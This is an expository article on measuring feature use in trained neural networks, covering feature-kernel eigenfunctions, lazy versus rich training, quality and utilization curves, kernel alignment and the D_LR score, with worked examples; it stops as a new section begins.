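# Counting the features a trained neural network uses: effective dimension and a kernel-alignment score

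## Background: the last layer, its features and two kinds of training

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. In most networks that classify things, the last layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, and the network outputs the class with the highest total. The numbers that enter this last layer are the network's features. The earlier layers compute them in steps that are hard to follow, but the last layer is an ordinary linear model, which statisticians understand well. We can therefore ask fairly precisely how many of its features a trained network uses.

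Networks that perform similarly well can use very different numbers of features. One may rely on a handful that training built for the task, while another combines hundreds that came from its random starting weights. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, developed measures that distinguish such networks without using accuracy. The measures build on older results about linear models.

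### Features as functions of the input

Take a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. An image x goes in, and the layers before the last one turn it into p numbers, Φ_1(x), …, Φ_p(x), where p is typically several hundred or a few thousand. The rule Φ that produces these numbers from the image is the feature map. The last layer then computes ten scores, each of the form

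f(x) = w_1 Φ_1(x) + … + w_p Φ_p(x) + b,

with its own weights w_j and its own constant b. (One can drop b from the algebra by counting the constant function 1 as one more feature.)

It helps to think of a feature as a function of the input and to forget about the unit in the network that computes it. Images arrive with some probability distribution q, and this gives a way to say how much two functions f and g overlap. Their inner product is the average of their product over the inputs:

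⟨f|g⟩ = E[f(x) g(x)], with x drawn from q.

Two functions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and ⟨f|f⟩ is the mean square size of f. Two units that respond strongly to the same images have a large inner product, and the second adds little to the first. This makes p a poor count of features. If all 512 units in a layer computed the same function, the last layer would have only one distinct feature to use.

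The feature kernel operator T sorts out the overlaps. It takes a function f and returns another function:

T[f](x′) = E[Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) f(x)] = Σ_j ⟨Φ_j|f⟩ Φ_j(x′).

T[f] is the sum of the features, each weighted by its overlap with f. T acts on functions as a symmetric matrix acts on vectors, and its eigenfunctions e_k are the directions it only stretches, so T[e_k] = ρ_k e_k. At most p eigenfunctions have an eigenvalue ρ_k above zero. These are orthogonal, each has mean square 1, and they span the same functions as the original features. The eigenvalue ρ_k = Σ_j ⟨Φ_j|e_k⟩² is the features' total squared overlap with e_k, so it measures how strongly they point along e_k. By convention, ρ_1 is the largest.

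Nam's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The example has two features with mean zero, variance 1.5 and covariance 0.5. The matrix M = E[ΦΦᵀ] therefore has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 1, with eigenvector (1, −1).

These are also the eigenvalues of T. To see why, take any eigenvector v of M, so that Mv = ρv, and build the function g(x) = vᵀΦ(x). Applying T gives

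T[g](x′) = Φ(x′)ᵀ E[Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ] v = Φ(x′)ᵀMv = ρ g(x′),

so g is an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. Its mean square is vᵀMv = ρ when v has length 1, and dividing by √ρ brings that to 1. In the example e_1 = (Φ_1 + Φ_2)/2 and e_2 = (Φ_1 − Φ_2)/√2. The two features tend to rise and fall together, so their sum is a stronger direction than their difference.

M is the uncentred covariance, which is computed without first subtracting each feature's average. This makes no difference in the thesis example, because the averages are zero. Adding 3 to both features, however, would raise every entry of M by 9 and make the eigenvalues 20 and 1. The top eigenfunction would then be close to a constant, with an average of about 0.95 and a mean square of 1. Nearly all of its strength would come from a part of the features that is the same for every image and so cannot help to tell a 3 from an 8. Activations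 in real networks often have large averages, since a common type of unit outputs only zero or positive numbers, so a count of features has to deal with the constant direction separately.

### Strong features come first

Suppose one freezes the feature map and trains only the last layer, for a single output f and a target function f*. Let the loss be half the mean squared error, L = ½E[(f(x) − f*(x))²], with so much data that the average over the training set equals the average over q. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it moves each weight against the slope of the loss:

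dw_j/dt = −∂L/∂w_j = −⟨Φ_j|f − f*⟩.

Since f is the sum of the w_jΦ_j, its own rate of change is the sum of these rates times the features, which is the definition of T over again:

df/dt = −Σ_j ⟨Φ_j|f − f*⟩ Φ_j = −T[f − f*].

Now write c_k = ⟨e_k|f⟩ for the coefficient of f on the k-th eigenfunction and c_k* for that of the target. Taking the inner product of both sides with e_k turns one equation about functions into p separate equations about numbers, dc_k/dt = −ρ_k(c_k − c_k*). If training starts from f = 0, the solution is

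c_k(t) = c_k* (1 − exp(−ρ_k t)).

Each coefficient approaches its target at a rate set by its eigenvalue. (A learning rate, or a loss without the ½, only rescales time.) In the two-feature example, the coefficient on e_1 gets 90 percent of the way at t ≈ 1.15 and the coefficient on e_2 at t ≈ 2.3. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 needs t ≈ 230, so in practice training may stop first. No amount of training can fit any part of f* outside the span of the features.

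With limited data, a feature's strength affects how much of it the model learns, as well as when. When there are more features than training points, many different functions fit the points perfectly, and gradient flow from zero converges to one that relies on strong features. Nam quotes a result from the theory of kernel regression that, with n training points, the model recovers on average a share ρ_k/(ρ_k + κ) of the target's k-th coefficient, where κ is the positive constant that makes the shares add up to n. The model therefore recovers nearly all of the coefficient when the feature's strength ρ_k is much larger than κ, and almost none when it is much smaller.

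The thesis illustrates the effect with two linear models. Each has ten parameters and uses the same ten sine waves as features, so both can express the same functions. The strength of a wave falls steeply with its frequency in the first model and rises steeply in the second. When fitted to the same four data points, the first model produces a slowly varying curve and the second a rapidly oscillating one.

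However, a strong feature is not necessarily useful, because strength depends only on the features, while usefulness also depends on what the network has to predict. In two further experiments, Nam keeps the strengths the same and changes the target. The model has 2,000 sine features, of which the first five are strong, and 100 training points. When the target is the first sine wave, the fitted curve follows it closely, and thin spikes at the data points absorb the noise in the labels. When the target is the tenth wave, the five strong features fit as much of the data as they can, spikes at the data points fit the rest, and the curve misses the target almost everywhere else.

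### Lazy and rich training

Real training changes every layer, so it also changes Φ and therefore T. In lazy training, the features barely change from their random initial values, and the network behaves like a linear model throughout. In rich training, the features change substantially.

The feature map of a lazy network is not quite frozen, because the weights in all its layers move a little. Together, these small moves change the output a lot. The network resembles a linear model with one feature for every weight, which is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. For the last-layer weight w_j this rate is Φ_j, so the last-layer features are part of a much larger set.

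Most of what theorists can calculate about rich training comes from deep linear networks. These have several layers with no nonlinear step between them, so they can compute only what a single matrix could, but their learning is still nonlinear. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should solve models of this kind first to explain the behaviour of practical networks. They trace that behaviour to a feedback in which the layers amplify one another's growth.

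The smallest case already shows the feedback at work. Let z be one direction of the input, with mean square 1. A first weight a turns it into the feature az, whose strength is a², and a second weight b turns that into the output abz. The target is sz. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product c = ab follows dc/dt = 2c(s − c). The remaining error s − c is now multiplied by c, instead of by a constant as it was with a fixed feature. So c grows very slowly while it is small, then fast, then slowly again near the target s.

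If the network has two such directions, with s = 2 for the first and s = 1 for the second, and both products start at 0.001, the second has covered about 4 percent of its distance when the first is halfway. With fixed, equally strong features, both would reach halfway at the same time. If both products start at one millionth instead, the second has covered only about 0.14 percent when the first is halfway. The network learns the directions one after another, and smaller initial weights separate them more clearly in time.

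The directions absent from the target matter most for the count of features. They have s = 0, so the equation becomes dc/dt = −2c², and a product c that began tiny shrinks further. Since a² = c here, the strength of each feature ends up near s if the target contains that direction and near zero if it does not. Training on a target built from ten directions therefore produces ten strong features, whether the layer has fifty units or five thousand. This is called the low-rank bias of rich training, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix.

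The same two equations also describe the lazy case, in which the network fits the target while every feature stays about as strong as before. They keep a² − b² constant, whatever the starting values. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, with s = 1, the network can fit the target by raising b to about 0.1. Meanwhile a rises only to 10.0005, so the strength of the feature goes from 100 to 100.01. A neighbouring direction that starts with the same weights but isn't needed to fit the target stays at exactly 100. According to Nam, the scale of the initial weights, along with the scales of the targets and inputs, determines which of the two outcomes occurs in a linear network.

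The calculation assumes linear layers, small and balanced starting weights, and directions that do not interact. A practical image classifier satisfies none of these exactly, so the low-rank bias needs to be tested there. The idea still applies to some extent, since the thesis uses linear networks to explain neural collapse, a state seen late in training in which the features of each class shrink to a single point.

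Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that the split between lazy and rich training hides different kinds of feature learning, which depend on the learning algorithm, the architecture and the data. If they are right, two networks could be equally rich and still have changed in different ways, which a single number for richness would not show.

### Two meanings of feature learning

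Researchers use the phrase "feature learning" in two senses, and Nam's thesis includes both. It quotes Bengio and colleagues, who define it as finding representations that make it easier to build classifiers and other predictors. A few lines later, it defines feature learning in a deep network as any departure from training the last layer alone, which covers features that change even if they don't become more useful.

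How much the features change during training does not determine how useful they are. Suppose someone trains the digit classifier on randomly assigned labels. The earlier layers may have to change a great deal to fit those labels, but the resulting features may not help at all in reading digits. Now suppose an engineer takes a feature map that someone else trained on a million photographs, freezes it, and fits a new last layer for a related task. Those features may be excellent even though they don't change while the new layer is trained.

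In practice people blur the difference. Chou and colleagues say recent theories present the rich regime as the one where networks actively learn task-relevant features, which makes usefulness part of the definition of richness. Nam and colleagues rightly object that researchers often use accuracy as a stand-in for richness. If we call training rich because the network performs well, we can't test whether rich training improves performance. Their own score, D_LR, avoids this circularity by comparing the features with the network's actual outputs rather than the correct answers.

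### One paper in three versions

The paper's first version, from October 2024, did not start from this distinction. Its title was about visualising feature learning by diagonalizing the forward feature map. Much of it concerned a "minimum feature regime", in which a network ends up with only as many significant features as it needs to express its outputs, such as ten for ten classes. Networks whose features had changed but that used more than the minimum belonged to an "extended feature regime".

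Nam's thesis followed a month later and matched the minimum feature regime with the older term "rich training" and the extended regime with "lazy training". It also reported a strong correlation between how close a network stays to the minimum and how well it performs, but left explaining the correlation to future work.

A mid-2025 revision made lazy and rich training central to the paper by Nam and colleagues, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 with "dynamical richness" in its title. The abstract now opens with the observation that rich training and good predictions do not always go together. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the first version already described networks with equally few features but quite different accuracy. The score κ_CKA was also renamed D_LR, and "utility", the word for how much the learned function uses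 a feature, became "utilization". A result may hold in one version and be described differently in another, so it helps to distinguish the 2024 version, the 2025 version and the ICLR version.

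## How far the features span the target and the learned function

An eigenvalue measures the strength of the features along one eigenfunction, but not whether that eigenfunction is useful. Nam and colleagues therefore define two more numbers for each eigenfunction. Its quality is its overlap with the correct outputs, and its utilization is its overlap with the network's outputs.

The eigenfunctions depend on the network's features, not on the target. If someone relabels every image but doesn't change the network, the eigenfunctions and their order stay the same, and only their quality changes.

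### The definitions

A classifier with C classes has C target functions, where f*_i equals 1 on images of class i and 0 on all others. The target function space H* contains all weighted sums of these functions. The learned function space Ĥ contains all weighted sums of the network's C outputs. We compare an eigenfunction with a whole space because a useful feature may not match any single class. For example, a function that equals 1 on every 3 and every 8, and 0 elsewhere, is not the target for any digit, but it lies in H* and helps classify both digits.

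To compute the overlap, choose functions u_1, …, u_D that are orthogonal, have mean square 1 and together span H*. Their number D is the dimension of H*. The projection P* keeps the part of a function that lies in H*:

P*[e_k] = Σ_i ⟨u_i|e_k⟩ u_i.

The overlap of e_k with H* is the mean square of that part:

⟨e_k|P*[e_k]⟩ = Σ_i ⟨u_i|e_k⟩².

It is 1 if e_k lies entirely in H* and 0 if e_k is orthogonal to every correct output, and any valid choice of the u_i gives the same value. Dividing by the dimension gives the quality Q*_k. The utilization Q̂_k has the same form, with the projection P̂ onto the learned function space:

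Q*_k = ⟨e_k|P*[e_k]⟩ / dim H*, Q̂_k = ⟨e_k|P̂[e_k]⟩ / dim Ĥ.

Cumulative quality and cumulative utilization add these up over the k strongest eigenfunctions:

Π*(k) = Q*_1 + … + Q*_k, Π̂(k) = Q̂_1 + … + Q̂_k.

Neither curve ever falls as k grows, and neither can exceed 1.

With ten classes, H* has ten dimensions, so a single eigenfunction can contribute at most 0.1 to the total quality. The ten target functions add up to 1 on every image, so H* contains the constant function, and features that could express only a constant would still have a total quality of 0.1. In the 2024 version, Nam and colleagues centred the targets so that the ten values for each image add up to zero, which removes the constant and leaves nine dimensions.

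Some of the printed formulas differ from the ones above by squaring the overlap. The 2024 version does this for utilization but not for quality, and the ICLR version does it for both. The overlap is already a sum of squares, so squaring it again makes the total too small. Suppose the space has one dimension, spanned by u = (e_1 + e_2)/√2. Its overlap with each of the two eigenfunctions is ½, and these add up to 1, as they should for a function made entirely of e_1 and e_2. With the extra square, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If u drew equally on 100 eigenfunctions, the squared version would add up to only 0.01, so the error would be worst for lazy networks, whose outputs draw on many features. The extra square is probably a misprint, since the paper's appendix on estimation sums the squared inner products ⟨e_k|f_j⟩² without squaring the result.

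### A target on the weakest eigenfunction

A small example shows how the two measures can differ. Let the input be three independent fair coin flips x_1, x_2 and x_3, each either +1 or −1, and let the last-layer features be 2x_1, √2x_2 and x_3. The features are uncorrelated, so the eigenfunctions are x_1, x_2 and x_3, with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1. Let the target be x_3, the eigenfunction with the smallest eigenvalue. The target function space is then one-dimensional, and the three qualities are 0, 0 and 1.

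Now train only the last layer, without a constant term, on a single example: the input (1, 1, 1) with its label 1. Gradient flow from zero can move the weights only along the features of that example, (2, √2, 1), and it stops when the output reaches 1. Since 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, the weights end at (2, √2, 1)/7, and the learned function is

f̂(x) = (4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)/7.

The squares of the coefficients are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the utilizations are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21.

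| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue | Quality | Cumulative quality | Utilization | Cumulative utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| x_2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| x_3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The sign of f̂ always equals x_1, because the other two terms together are too small to outweigh the first. Predicting the target from this sign is therefore right on half of all inputs, no better than guessing. The features are still adequate, since a last layer with weights (0, 0, 1) would make no errors. Two more examples, (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), are enough for training to find those weights.

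If the target had been x_1, the first example would have had the same label, so training would have produced the same function, which would have been right on every input. Total quality is 1 for both targets, but the cumulative curve is at 1 from the start when the target is x_1 and stays at zero until the last step when it is x_3.

### What the totals mean

Total utilization, Π̂(p), is 1 for any network whose features include a constant, because every output is then a weighted sum of the features, and hence of the eigenfunctions e_k. The learned function space Ĥ has a basis of dim Ĥ orthogonal functions, each with mean square 1. Each basis function is a weighted sum of the e_k, so by Pythagoras its squared inner products with them add up to 1. Summing over the basis gives dim Ĥ, and dividing by dim Ĥ gives 1.

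The last layer's constant term b can break this rule if the features cannot produce a constant. In the coin example, the constant contributes half the mean square of the output x_1 + 1, so the total utilization would be ½. Counting the constant as an extra feature fixes this. In practice the effect should be small, because Nam and colleagues found that the strongest eigenfunction stayed close to a constant throughout training in every experiment except a one-dimensional toy model.

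Total quality has no such guarantee, because the correct outputs need not be weighted sums of the features. If the target in the coin example were x_1x_2, every quality would be zero, since this product is uncorrelated with each of the three flips. If the target were (x_3 + x_1x_2)/√2, the total would be ½.

Total quality is the share of the target's mean square that the best possible last layer could reproduce, averaged over the directions of H*. When the classes are equally common, all directions have the same size, so 1 minus the total quality is the smallest mean squared error any last layer can reach on these features, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero.

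### Reading the curves beside the eigenvalues

Nam and colleagues plot cumulative utilization and cumulative quality next to the eigenvalues, which they divide by the largest eigenvalue. For a fully rich network with ten classes, cumulative utilization reaches 1 at k = 10, and the eigenvalues drop sharply after the tenth. If the network also predicts well, cumulative quality is close to 1 at k = 10 too. In a lazy network, cumulative utilization rises slowly and the eigenvalues decrease gradually.

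The eigenvalue plot is necessary because utilization doesn't measure strong features that the last layer doesn't use. A network could build its outputs from ten eigenfunctions while its last-layer weights cancelled out a hundred others that were just as strong. Depending on the order of the eigenvalues, its utilization curve might look like a rich network's, but its eigenvalues would not drop after the tenth.

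The toy model is a four-layer network, 1,000 units wide, that takes a single number as input and learns a step function on the interval from −1 to 1. Before training, its leading eigenfunctions look like smooth polynomials, and it takes many of those to approximate a jump. During training, one feature becomes close to the step itself. That feature fits both the target and the network's output, so both curves rise much earlier than before training, and only a few eigenvalues remain significant.

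It is tempting to take the k at which cumulative utilization reaches 1 as the number of features in use, but this can be wrong. After the three training examples, the coin model uses only x_3, yet its curve reaches 1 at k = 3 because x_3 comes last in the order. An effective dimension avoids this problem. It is a number that says how many entries of a list matter, whatever their order. One such number is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ_k r_k ln r_k), where r_k is the k-th entry's share of the total and entries of zero add nothing. It equals m for a list of m equal entries, and for the utilizations of the coin model, which are now 0, 0 and 1, it equals 1.

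Individual values also become arbitrary when eigenvalues are equal, as they nearly are among the leading directions of a rich network. If x_1 and x_2 had equal eigenvalues, (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2 would be equally valid eigenfunctions. With the second pair, a target of x_1 would have qualities of ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 0. The cumulative value at k = 2 is 1 with either pair, so it is safest to read the curves at the end of a group of similar eigenvalues.

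Even so, the individual values can show a trend. Nam and colleagues tracked them as ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The stronger eigenfunctions had higher quality and utilization during training. This differs from what theorists found in rich linear networks, where the features line up with the target before they grow strong.

### Cumulative power

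The quality curve has an older relative. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), studied linear models on fixed features. They defined the cumulative power C(k) as the proportion of the target's mean square that lies on the k strongest eigenfunctions. If a_j is the list of the target's coefficients on e_j, one for each output, then

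C(k) = (|a_1|² + … + |a_k|²) / Σ_j |a_j|²,

where the sum in the denominator also covers directions that the features cannot express.

They proved that if two targets share the same kernel and data, and the cumulative power C(k) is higher for one of them at every k, the model has a lower error on that target, relative to the target's size, for every training set size. They call this match between kernel and target "task-model alignment". The coin example is an extreme case, where C(1) is 1 for the easy target and 0 for the hard one.

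*A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) applies the measure to the layers of trained networks. It also gives a rule of thumb for reading the curve. If the k-th eigenvalue is far smaller than the one before it and far larger than the one after it, a model trained on about 1/ρ_k examples learns the target's first k components and almost nothing of the rest. The height of the curve at k, C(k), is then roughly the share of the target that the model has learned, and the relative error is about 1 − C(k).

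Cumulative power and cumulative quality are the same for equally common classes, but they differ when the target is larger in some directions than in others. For example, if the two outputs of a regression are 2u_1 and u_2, cumulative power gives the first direction a weight of 4/5, while quality gives each direction a weight of 1/2. Cumulative power is more useful for judging the size of the error than quality, which better shows how much of the space the features cover. Nam and colleagues mainly add utilization, which has no counterpart in the earlier work because cumulative power concerns only the correct answers.

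The theorem assumes that the features are fixed and that a linear model is fitted to them from scratch, but a real network trains its last layer together with the earlier layers. Canatar and Pehlevan note that their networks did not end up doing regression on the last-layer features. So even when the quality curve is high, a network's error may not be as low as the theory would predict for a linear model.

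### Kernel-target alignment

A still older measure compresses the comparison into one number. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, introduced a similarity between a kernel and a learning task. The task has a kernel of its own, K*(x, x′) = Σ_i f*_i(x) f*_i(x′), which is large when two inputs have the same correct output. The alignment of a kernel K with it is

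A = Tr(KK*) / √(Tr(KK) Tr(K*K*)),

where the trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For equally common classes this works out, in the terms used here, as

A = √D · Σ_k ρ_k Q*_k / √(Σ_k ρ_k²).

Alignment is therefore a sum of qualities weighted by strength. In the coin example, it is 4/√21 ≈ 0.87 for the target x_1 and 1/√21 ≈ 0.22 for the target x_3.

The alignment score does not distinguish between two different problems. The target ½x_1 + (√3/2)x_1x_2 has an alignment of 4 × ¼ / √21, which is also about 0.22. A quarter of its mean square lies on the strongest eigenfunction and the rest lies outside the span of the features. No last layer can therefore reproduce more than a quarter of its mean square, while the right last layer reproduces x_3 completely. More data would solve the problem with x_3, but fitting the other target requires different features. The quality curves show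 the difference, since the curve for x_3 ends at 1 and the curve for the other target ends at 0.25.

A large constant part in the features can also distort the alignment. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh therefore based their methods in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) on a version that removes the constant first. Canatar and Pehlevan used this centred version, CKA, for their networks.

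### Why quality needs test data

Features can appear to span the target on the training set even when they don't span it over all inputs. The product x_1x_2 has zero quality over all eight possible inputs of the coin example. But on the three training inputs (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), it takes the values 1, −1 and −1, and so does x_1 + x_2 − x_3. Quality computed from those three inputs alone would total 1. The same happens with any labels, even random ones, once there are as many independent features as examples. A network that trains all its layers can reach a total of 1 with far fewer features, because training can fit the features to the labels.

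Canatar and Pehlevan found that a network can generalize poorly even when its top features span the training labels. They trained 48 variants of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the 36 that classified more than 95 percent of the training images correctly. Test accuracy among these ranged from 58.2 to 94.7 percent. Even in the worst network, the training labels lay almost evenly on the first ten eigenfunctions of the last layer, as one would hope to see in a good network. The best and worst networks differed in their eigenvalues. The best network's last-layer kernel had shrunk from 256 dimensions to about ten, while the worst network's had kept its many dimensions.

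The eigenvalues don't fully explain how well a network generalizes either. A third network had an alignment of nearly 1 with the training labels in its last two layers, but its test accuracy was only 75.2 percent. Over all 36 networks, CKA with the target had a correlation of 0.53 with test accuracy when the researchers measured CKA on training images and 0.85 when they used test images. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they averaged the test-image values over all the layers, so measuring only the last layer leaves out part of what makes a network generalize.

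We can measure quality on test images because the eigenfunction e_k(x) = v_kᵀΦ(x)/√ρ_k, where v_k is the k-th eigenvector of the matrix M, can be evaluated on any input. Nam and colleagues compute v_k and ρ_k from training images, evaluate e_k on test images, and take its inner products with the correct outputs for those test images. The test set should contain more images than there are features, or the problem with the three coin inputs will recur.

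### Moving features to another task

Total quality is well suited to judging features trained for another task, because it separates what the features contain from what a particular last layer has learned. For example, someone could train a ResNet18 to recognize handwritten digits, freeze its 512 last-layer features, and fit a new last layer for CIFAR-10.

If total quality on the new task were 0.25, the best possible last layer would still leave three quarters of the mean squared error, even with all 512 features. Accuracy could be better than that error suggests, because a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, even if its outputs are far from 0 and 1. Raising total quality requires training the earlier layers as well, which changes the eigenfunctions.

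## The score: comparing the features with the smallest set that would suffice

Quality and utilization curves take practice to read, and it is hard to rank many networks by looking at plots, so Nam and colleagues also condense the comparison into one number between 0 and 1, D_LR, where LR stands for low rank. A network scores 0 if its features are the smallest set from which the last layer could build the network's outputs. The score rises as the features differ more from that set. It does not depend on the correct answers.

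### The smallest sufficient set

Every output is a weighted sum of the features, so a network with C linearly independent outputs needs at least C independent features. Nam and colleagues describe the ideal set through its kernel operator, which they call the minimum projection operator:

T_MP[u] = a_1⟨1|u⟩1 + a_2 P̂[u].

Here 1 is the constant function, P̂ is the projection onto the learned function space Ĥ, and a_1 and a_2 are positive numbers. The operator multiplies any mean-zero function in Ĥ by a_2 and maps any function orthogonal to both Ĥ and the constant function to zero. Features with this operator are therefore equally strong in every direction the outputs span, except perhaps the constant one, and have no strength in any other direction.

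If a digit classifier outputs exactly 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and the digits are equally common, then its ten outputs, plus one unit with the same value c on every image, would be features with this operator. The inner product of the features would be 1 + c² for two images of the same digit and c² for two images of different digits. The constant has a separate strength because the strongest eigenfunction of a trained network is usually close to constant.

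The score requires the features to be equally strong as well as few in number. These are separate requirements, since ten features of unequal strength span the same functions as ten equal ones. The equal-strength requirement fits the theory of rich training. In the small linear network described earlier, each feature ended up about as strong as the target was large in that direction. A target with equally common classes is equally large in all its directions, so the features should end up equally strong. But if the target has size 2 in one direction and 1 in another, the features end up with strengths 2 and 1, and the network scores 0.05 even though its training was as rich as it could be. Nam and colleagues list as a limitation that the present form of T_MP suits only targets whose outputs are orthogonal and equally large.

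The size of the smallest set depends on the number of independent outputs, which need not equal the number of classes. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on handwritten digits to output the digit as a single number, with any output between 6.5 and 7.5 counted as a 7. The trained network used one feature apart from the constant, whereas the same architecture with ten outputs used ten.

### Comparing two kernels

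The next step is to measure how similar T is to T_MP. The usual tool is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing the layers of neural networks. The units of two layers do not correspond to one another, so one cannot compare them unit by unit. One can, however, tabulate how similar each layer makes every pair of inputs, and then compare the two tables. For the operators used here,

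CKA(T, T_MP) = Tr(T_c M_c) / √(Tr(T_c²) Tr(M_c²)),

where T_c and M_c are T and T_MP after centring, which subtracts from each feature its average over the inputs. This is the kernel-target alignment formula with centring added and T_MP in place of the labels' kernel. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels. It cannot be negative here, because neither operator has negative eigenvalues. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, where they used CKA to compare each layer's kernel with the labels, note that it equals 1 only if one centred kernel is a multiple of the other.

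The score is the distance from that perfect match:

D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP).

CKA does not change when all the features are rotated or multiplied by the same number. It does change when a single direction is stretched, even though the last layer could undo the stretch by shrinking a weight. Kornblith and colleagues defend this by arguing that gradient descent is also sensitive to the strength of a direction. They also prove that any index unaffected by such stretching gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

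There is a simpler reason to make D_LR sensitive to the features' strength. A network's outputs are weighted sums of its features, plus the last layer's constant, so a linear regression on the features predicts the outputs perfectly whether the network is rich or lazy. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores strength, would therefore find a perfect match in every network.

### What centring removes

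In the thesis example with two features, adding 3 to both raised the larger eigenvalue from 2 to 20. Centring brings it back to 2. Centring also removes the term a_1⟨1|u⟩1 from T_MP, and a_2 cancels because CKA ignores overall scale, so neither a_1 nor a_2 has to be chosen.

Without centring, the choice of a_1 could decide the result. Suppose a ten-class network has a constant direction of strength 20 and 27 other directions of strength 1, and its outputs use only nine of the 27. If we set a_1 to match the strength of the constant, the constant dominates both kernels and the uncentred alignment is √(409/427) ≈ 0.98. The score would then be 0.02, which looks nearly perfect, whereas with centring it is 0.42. Setting a_1 close to zero makes the score too high instead: a network with the same constant and exactly nine other directions, all used, would score 0.55 instead of 0.

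*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* supports centring with a two-class example. The uncentred alignment with the labels is √(α² + (1 − α)²), where α is the proportion of inputs in one class, so it is only 0.71 when the classes are equal in size. The centred alignment is 1 for any mix of the two classes. One kernel that gives these values equals 2 for inputs of the same class and 0 for inputs of different classes. This is the labels' own kernel, whose entries are +1 or −1, with 1 added to every entry, and its centred alignment is 1 because centring removes the added 1.

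As a side effect, T can score 0 without having exactly the form of T_MP. For example, if we add 3 to just one feature of an ideal set, the score stays at 0, but the strongest eigenfunction is no longer exactly constant, so T loses that form. This is harmless because the last layer's constant term can cancel the shift.

### The score worked out by hand

The coin example is small enough to show the whole calculation. Its features are 2x_1, √2x_2 and x_3, all with mean zero, and only the last layer trains. After one training example, the output is (4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)/7. The learned function space then has a single direction, u = (4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)/√21, and M_c is the projection onto it (taking a_2 = 1). The numerator of CKA is

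⟨u|T[u]⟩ = (16 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 1)/21 = 73/21 ≈ 3.48.

The denominator is √(4² + 2² + 1²) = √21 ≈ 4.58, because the projection contributes a factor of 1. CKA is therefore 0.76 and the score is 0.24.

After three examples, the output is x_3. The numerator falls to 1, CKA falls to 0.22, and the score rises to 0.78. The score gets worse, even though accuracy on the target x_3 rises from 50 to 100 percent, because the output has moved from the strong features to the weakest one.

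The features never changed. D_LR measures how well the features and the outputs match at one moment, so neither a change in the score nor a low score shows that the features have changed. If the target had been x_1, training on the same three inputs would have led to the output x_1 and a score of 0.13 without changing the features.

If the classes are equally common and the network reproduces the labels exactly, the learned and target function spaces are the same, and D_LR equals 1 minus the centred kernel-target alignment. D_LR ignores the labels, but this makes no difference to its value on training images that the network has fitted perfectly. It does matter early in training and on test images that the network gets wrong.

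### A closed form

The definition reduces to a short formula for a classifier. If the learned function space has dimension C and contains the constant, as it does when the outputs add up to 1, its other C − 1 directions can be chosen to have mean zero. Centring then removes the constant from T_MP and leaves a_2P̂_0, where P̂_0 is the projection onto those C − 1 directions.

Write λ_k for the eigenvalues of the centred feature covariance and V = Σ_k λ_k for the total variance of the features. The three traces in CKA are:

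Tr(M_c²) = a_2²(C − 1), because applying a projection twice is the same as applying it once, and its trace is the number of directions it keeps;

Tr(T_c²) = Σ_k λ_k²;

Tr(T_c M_c) = a_2 V_in, where V_in is the part of the features' variance that lies in the learned function space.

Putting these together gives

CKA = V_in / √((C − 1) Σ_k λ_k²).

Now multiply and divide by V. With s = V_in/V for the share of the variance that lies in the learned function space, and R = V²/Σ_k λ_k²,

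D_LR = 1 − s √(R/(C − 1)).

R is the participation ratio, one of several ways to turn a list of eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions. It equals m when there are m equal eigenvalues and approaches 1 when one eigenvalue dominates. Kornblith and colleagues list the share s among their similarity measures, as the proportion of variance explained when linear regression predicts one representation from another. Here, s is the proportion of the features' variance that linear regression could recover from the network's outputs, whereas the last layer computes the outputs from the features.

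A real network's outputs rarely add up to exactly 1 on every image, so its learned function space may contain a nearly constant function instead of an exactly constant one. The formula is still a good approximation, because centring leaves very little of that function and the remainder enters M_c with a very small weight. But if a ten-class network's outputs are centred first and then projected onto their span, the remainder counts as a full tenth direction, which the features may hardly contain. An otherwise ideal network would then score 0.05 instead of 0. For a regression network with a single output, the C − 1 in the formula becomes 1.

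### Different features, equal scores

The score rises when the features vary in directions that the outputs do not use, and also when the used directions are unequally strong, so a high score can come from either. Two networks with ten classes show the problem.

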